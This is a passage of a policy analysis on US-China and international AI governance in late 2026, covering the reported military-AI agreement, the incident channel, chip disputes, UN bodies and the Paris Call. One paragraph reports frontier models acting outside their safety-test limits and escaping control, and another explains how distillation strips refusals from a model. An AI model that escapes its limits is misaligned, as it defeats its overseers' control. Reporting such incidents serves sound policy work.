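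Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

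China's account of the meeting does not include this agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi had expressed this general wish before, and the article presents it as his own view. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement from either side that mentions the military agreement.

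Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" begins without a human. Suppose a general approves an air campaign and an AI system then chooses 500 targets without human review. The general's approval would satisfy the second version, but each of the system's choices would violate the first. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

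Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. Leaders sometimes agree in private to things their diplomats are not ready to write down, and China had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in November 2024. But both governments put the nuclear statement in writing, so each can quote it to the other. Xi published nothing about the Shenzhen agreement that a Chinese officer could cite if ordered to automate a missile battery.

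Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same trip he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. These positions are compatible if the guardrails bind only the United States and China and both can easily abandon them.

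### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua nor Reuters, in its account of Bessent's CNBC interview, reported a separate session between officials. The promised round may have been only part of the presidents' conversation, and in early December it was still unclear whether the two sides had exchanged any testing methods.

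The details of the incident channel are also unclear. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it and what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. There is no public sign that either government has used it.

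Commentators compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was a teleprinter link with operators at both ends, and leaders first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Such a link is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

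Each country already has incidents it could have reported. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists models that acted outside the limits of their safety tests in 2026, including models from OpenAI, Google (Gemini) and Moonshot AI (Kimi K3). The governments would have to decide whether an escape counts if it harms only the developer, and whether to report one before they understand it. An early warning helps the other side most, but it may be wrong, and it reveals to a rival which models are hard to control.

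Even a hotline that worked perfectly would mainly help with accidents, because a government planning a cyberattack will not use it to warn the target. A government might still use the hotline to deny responsibility for someone else's attack, which could prevent a mistaken retaliation.

Some former American officials think talking is worthwhile even without results. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI. Chow quotes her as adding that without it, the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a good reason for American officials to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say very little.

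### What Washington and Beijing still dispute

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities through distillation, or training on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might look like that of an ordinary busy customer.

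Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations, because the companies making them hold the records. Developers also routinely distill their own models, and it is debatable whether distilling a competitor's model is theft or a breach of contract. Beijing portrays the complaints as an attempt to protect a monopoly. Asia Times (2026) predicted that intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda in September, but China's list of eight results does not mention it.

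Distillation affects safety as well as profits. A developer can remove every refusal from the answers it collects, so the new model may learn the original's programming skill but not its tendency to refuse harmful requests. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use the new model.

The dispute could also damage the new talks. A foreign tester allowed to ask a model a million questions can keep the answers, so American companies will be reluctant to let Chinese officials test their models thoroughly. If Washington used the incident channel to complain about distillation, Beijing might start treating every alert as an accusation.

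The other main dispute is over chips. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent later said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought the new restrictions would test the fragile truce between the two countries.

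A government can restrict a rival's access to chips and still warn it about accidents, as enemies did during the Cold War. It is harder to combine those restrictions with a limit on AI development, as Beijing's reply to Amodei showed. Bessent has not proposed such a limit, and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue he described contains no commitment to slow down.

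### The Security Council and the rest of the United Nations

On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in the United States, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Roytburg reports that both asked governments to write shared rules. Dario Amodei suggested starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to check each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reports and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

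The suggested ban would add little to international law by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make such weapons by any method. A new agreement would be more useful if it required each government to make its developers test models for this danger and block the release of any that failed. Several of the largest developers already run such tests, so the requirement would mainly affect companies that have never run them.

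A speech to the Council does not oblige anyone to act, and the United States or China could veto any binding resolution. But company leaders went on record at the meeting asking for regulation, which makes it harder for their own lobbyists to call every rule unworkable. Those leaders also have a commercial interest in strict rules, because such rules burden smaller competitors more.

The UN has also created two permanent forums, both limited to civilian uses of AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and report on AI's risks and benefits. Their reports are meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against.

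A shared scientific report could still help countries that cannot test models themselves. A health minister in Ghana, for example, could learn which biological risks are backed by good evidence without relying on a company's advertising. But the experts have no power to inspect a laboratory, so they will know about an unreleased model only what its developer chooses to tell them.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue it.

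A year is a short time to agree on a treaty, but it has been done. In June 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty on outer space, and the UN General Assembly endorsed an agreed text that December. It banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither country badly wanted to do. Countries could agree on an AI framework as quickly if the United States and China both wanted one and it banned only things they were willing to give up, but the American president currently opposes global rules of any kind.

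### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

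The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. Some frontier developers, including OpenAI, signed even though their government did not. This is useful because a French official could hear about an incident at OpenAI without waiting for Washington to pass on the news. But the companies decide when outside testing is appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also already accepted outside assessment under September's White House Accord, so the Paris Call probably changed little about which models get tested.

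Measured against the four degrees of cooperation, the year's agreements look modest:

| Agreement | Degree promised | Degree reached by early December | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Talking, with some sharing of test methods | 1 | Any known exchange of methods |
| US-China incident channel | Sharing information | 1 | Staff, a definition of an incident and any known use |
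| Human control of military decisions | A limit, but without checks | 1 | A text that both governments accept |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Talking and shared science | 1, with some of 2 | Access to developers' private evidence |
| Paris Call | Sharing information | 1 | Deadlines, and the two leading AI powers |

The New Delhi declaration also belongs to the first degree, as does China's cooperation organisation until its members adopt the common standards it plans.

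The ratings for the incident channel and the Paris Call could rise quickly, since a single useful warning would be real information sharing. Secrecy may also hide some cooperation. If China had privately warned the United States in October about a dangerous model, neither government would necessarily have announced it.

### A coalition of democracies or a body open to all

Governments that want stronger agreements have to decide whom to include. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that democracies form a coalition first. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines but deny them to adversaries. They would also use compatible safety tests, defend each other against AI-enabled attacks and refuse to use AI for repression at home. Other countries could join once they met these standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually will.

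Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If he is right, who leads matters a great deal, and democracies have good reason to pool their advantages. A small group of countries with similar laws can also agree on tests faster than 193 UN members can. The members would control most of the chip supply, so they could offer newcomers something valuable.

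In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation in Tokyo, Ryan (2026) answers that the dangers would not stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan argues that a closed group would lack verification, because inspectors must go where the risks are, not only where governments trust each other. It would also lack legitimacy, because countries are less willing to follow rules they did not help write. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many badly exposed.

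Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verification before the next major leap in AI capability. The most exposed countries would help set standards for tests and reports, and arms control experts would design inspections that can work between rivals. A body not limited to one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Both sides can find support in history. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166. Outsiders joined because they wanted access to the members' markets, much as Amodei hopes countries will join an AI coalition for access to chips. But the Soviet Union never joined, and China took 15 years to negotiate its entry. An AI coalition that excluded China for that long would fail at its most important task.

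Ryan's preferred example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which included rivals from the start. Any country could join, but the treaty let only five keep their nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the text between themselves. An AI body with real power over dangerous systems would probably also need a bargain between the United States and China before other countries voted. Ryan does not explain how to get an American government that voted against a panel of scientists to agree to such a bargain.

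The coalition has its own practical problems. The United States has supported a huge AI data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, so Washington would have to either exclude a partner or relax the rules on repression. India is a democracy but has bought Russian arms for decades and is reluctant to join blocs. Denying chips to China would, like the existing export controls, make inspections there harder to negotiate.

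Governments could choose different members for different tasks. Allies could share chips and defend each other's networks, while any country could join a system for incident alerts or a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. Amodei's later proposals are closer to this approach, since he asked the Security Council for agreements that every country could accept. Ryan is right that inspections and alerts have to include rivals. But a universal body will be slow, as Amodei says, and Ryan's argument doesn't require democracies to wait for it before coordinating their own tests.

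### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

GCSP's essay argues for starting small because governments rarely begin with a comprehensive treaty. It gives the examples of aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, in which countries began with narrow, practical measures and added to them. It argues that major powers already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. Their rules are also becoming more alike. South Korea and China both use a threshold near 10²⁶ operations to identify the most powerful models, and an American draft bill proposes a similar one. The essay suggests that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours, as New York's law already requires.

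Similar rules make an agreement between countries easier to write. If American and Chinese companies already have to report an incident to their own governments within three days, officials only have to agree to share those reports with each other. Similar rules are not themselves an agreement, though, because each country can change its own without asking the others.

Small agreements can also build trust. When one side sends an accurate warning and the other does not exploit it, both learn something about how the other behaves. In the assurance games discussed earlier, this evidence can be enough to make restraint stable. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within two months of the June 1963 nuclear hotline agreement, though lingering fear from the Cuban missile crisis probably did more than the hotline to bring it about.

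Critics worry that governments are making small agreements instead of setting real limits. A president can point to a dialogue and a hotline and tell worried voters that the problem is under control. In the same week that Trump held talks with China, he declared that he wanted to leave AI where it was. Governments have made empty promises before. In 1928, they began signing a pact that renounced war as an instrument of policy, and within 11 years many of the signatories were fighting each other.

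The stronger objection is that there may not be enough time to build trust. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, nine years after setting up their hotline. If AI companies automate most of their own research by 2028, as some of their leaders expect, trust that grows at that speed will come too late. Governments would have to negotiate limits while still learning whether the other side answers hotline calls.

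Much depends on whether a small agreement produces something a larger one can use. Future inspectors could use a joint definition of an AI incident, a pair of offices whose staff know each other, or a test that both countries have run on the same model. Another statement that AI should remain under human control would not help them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the people who run the incident channel and publish what counts as an incident. Neither step would slow any company, so failing to take both would be a bad sign.
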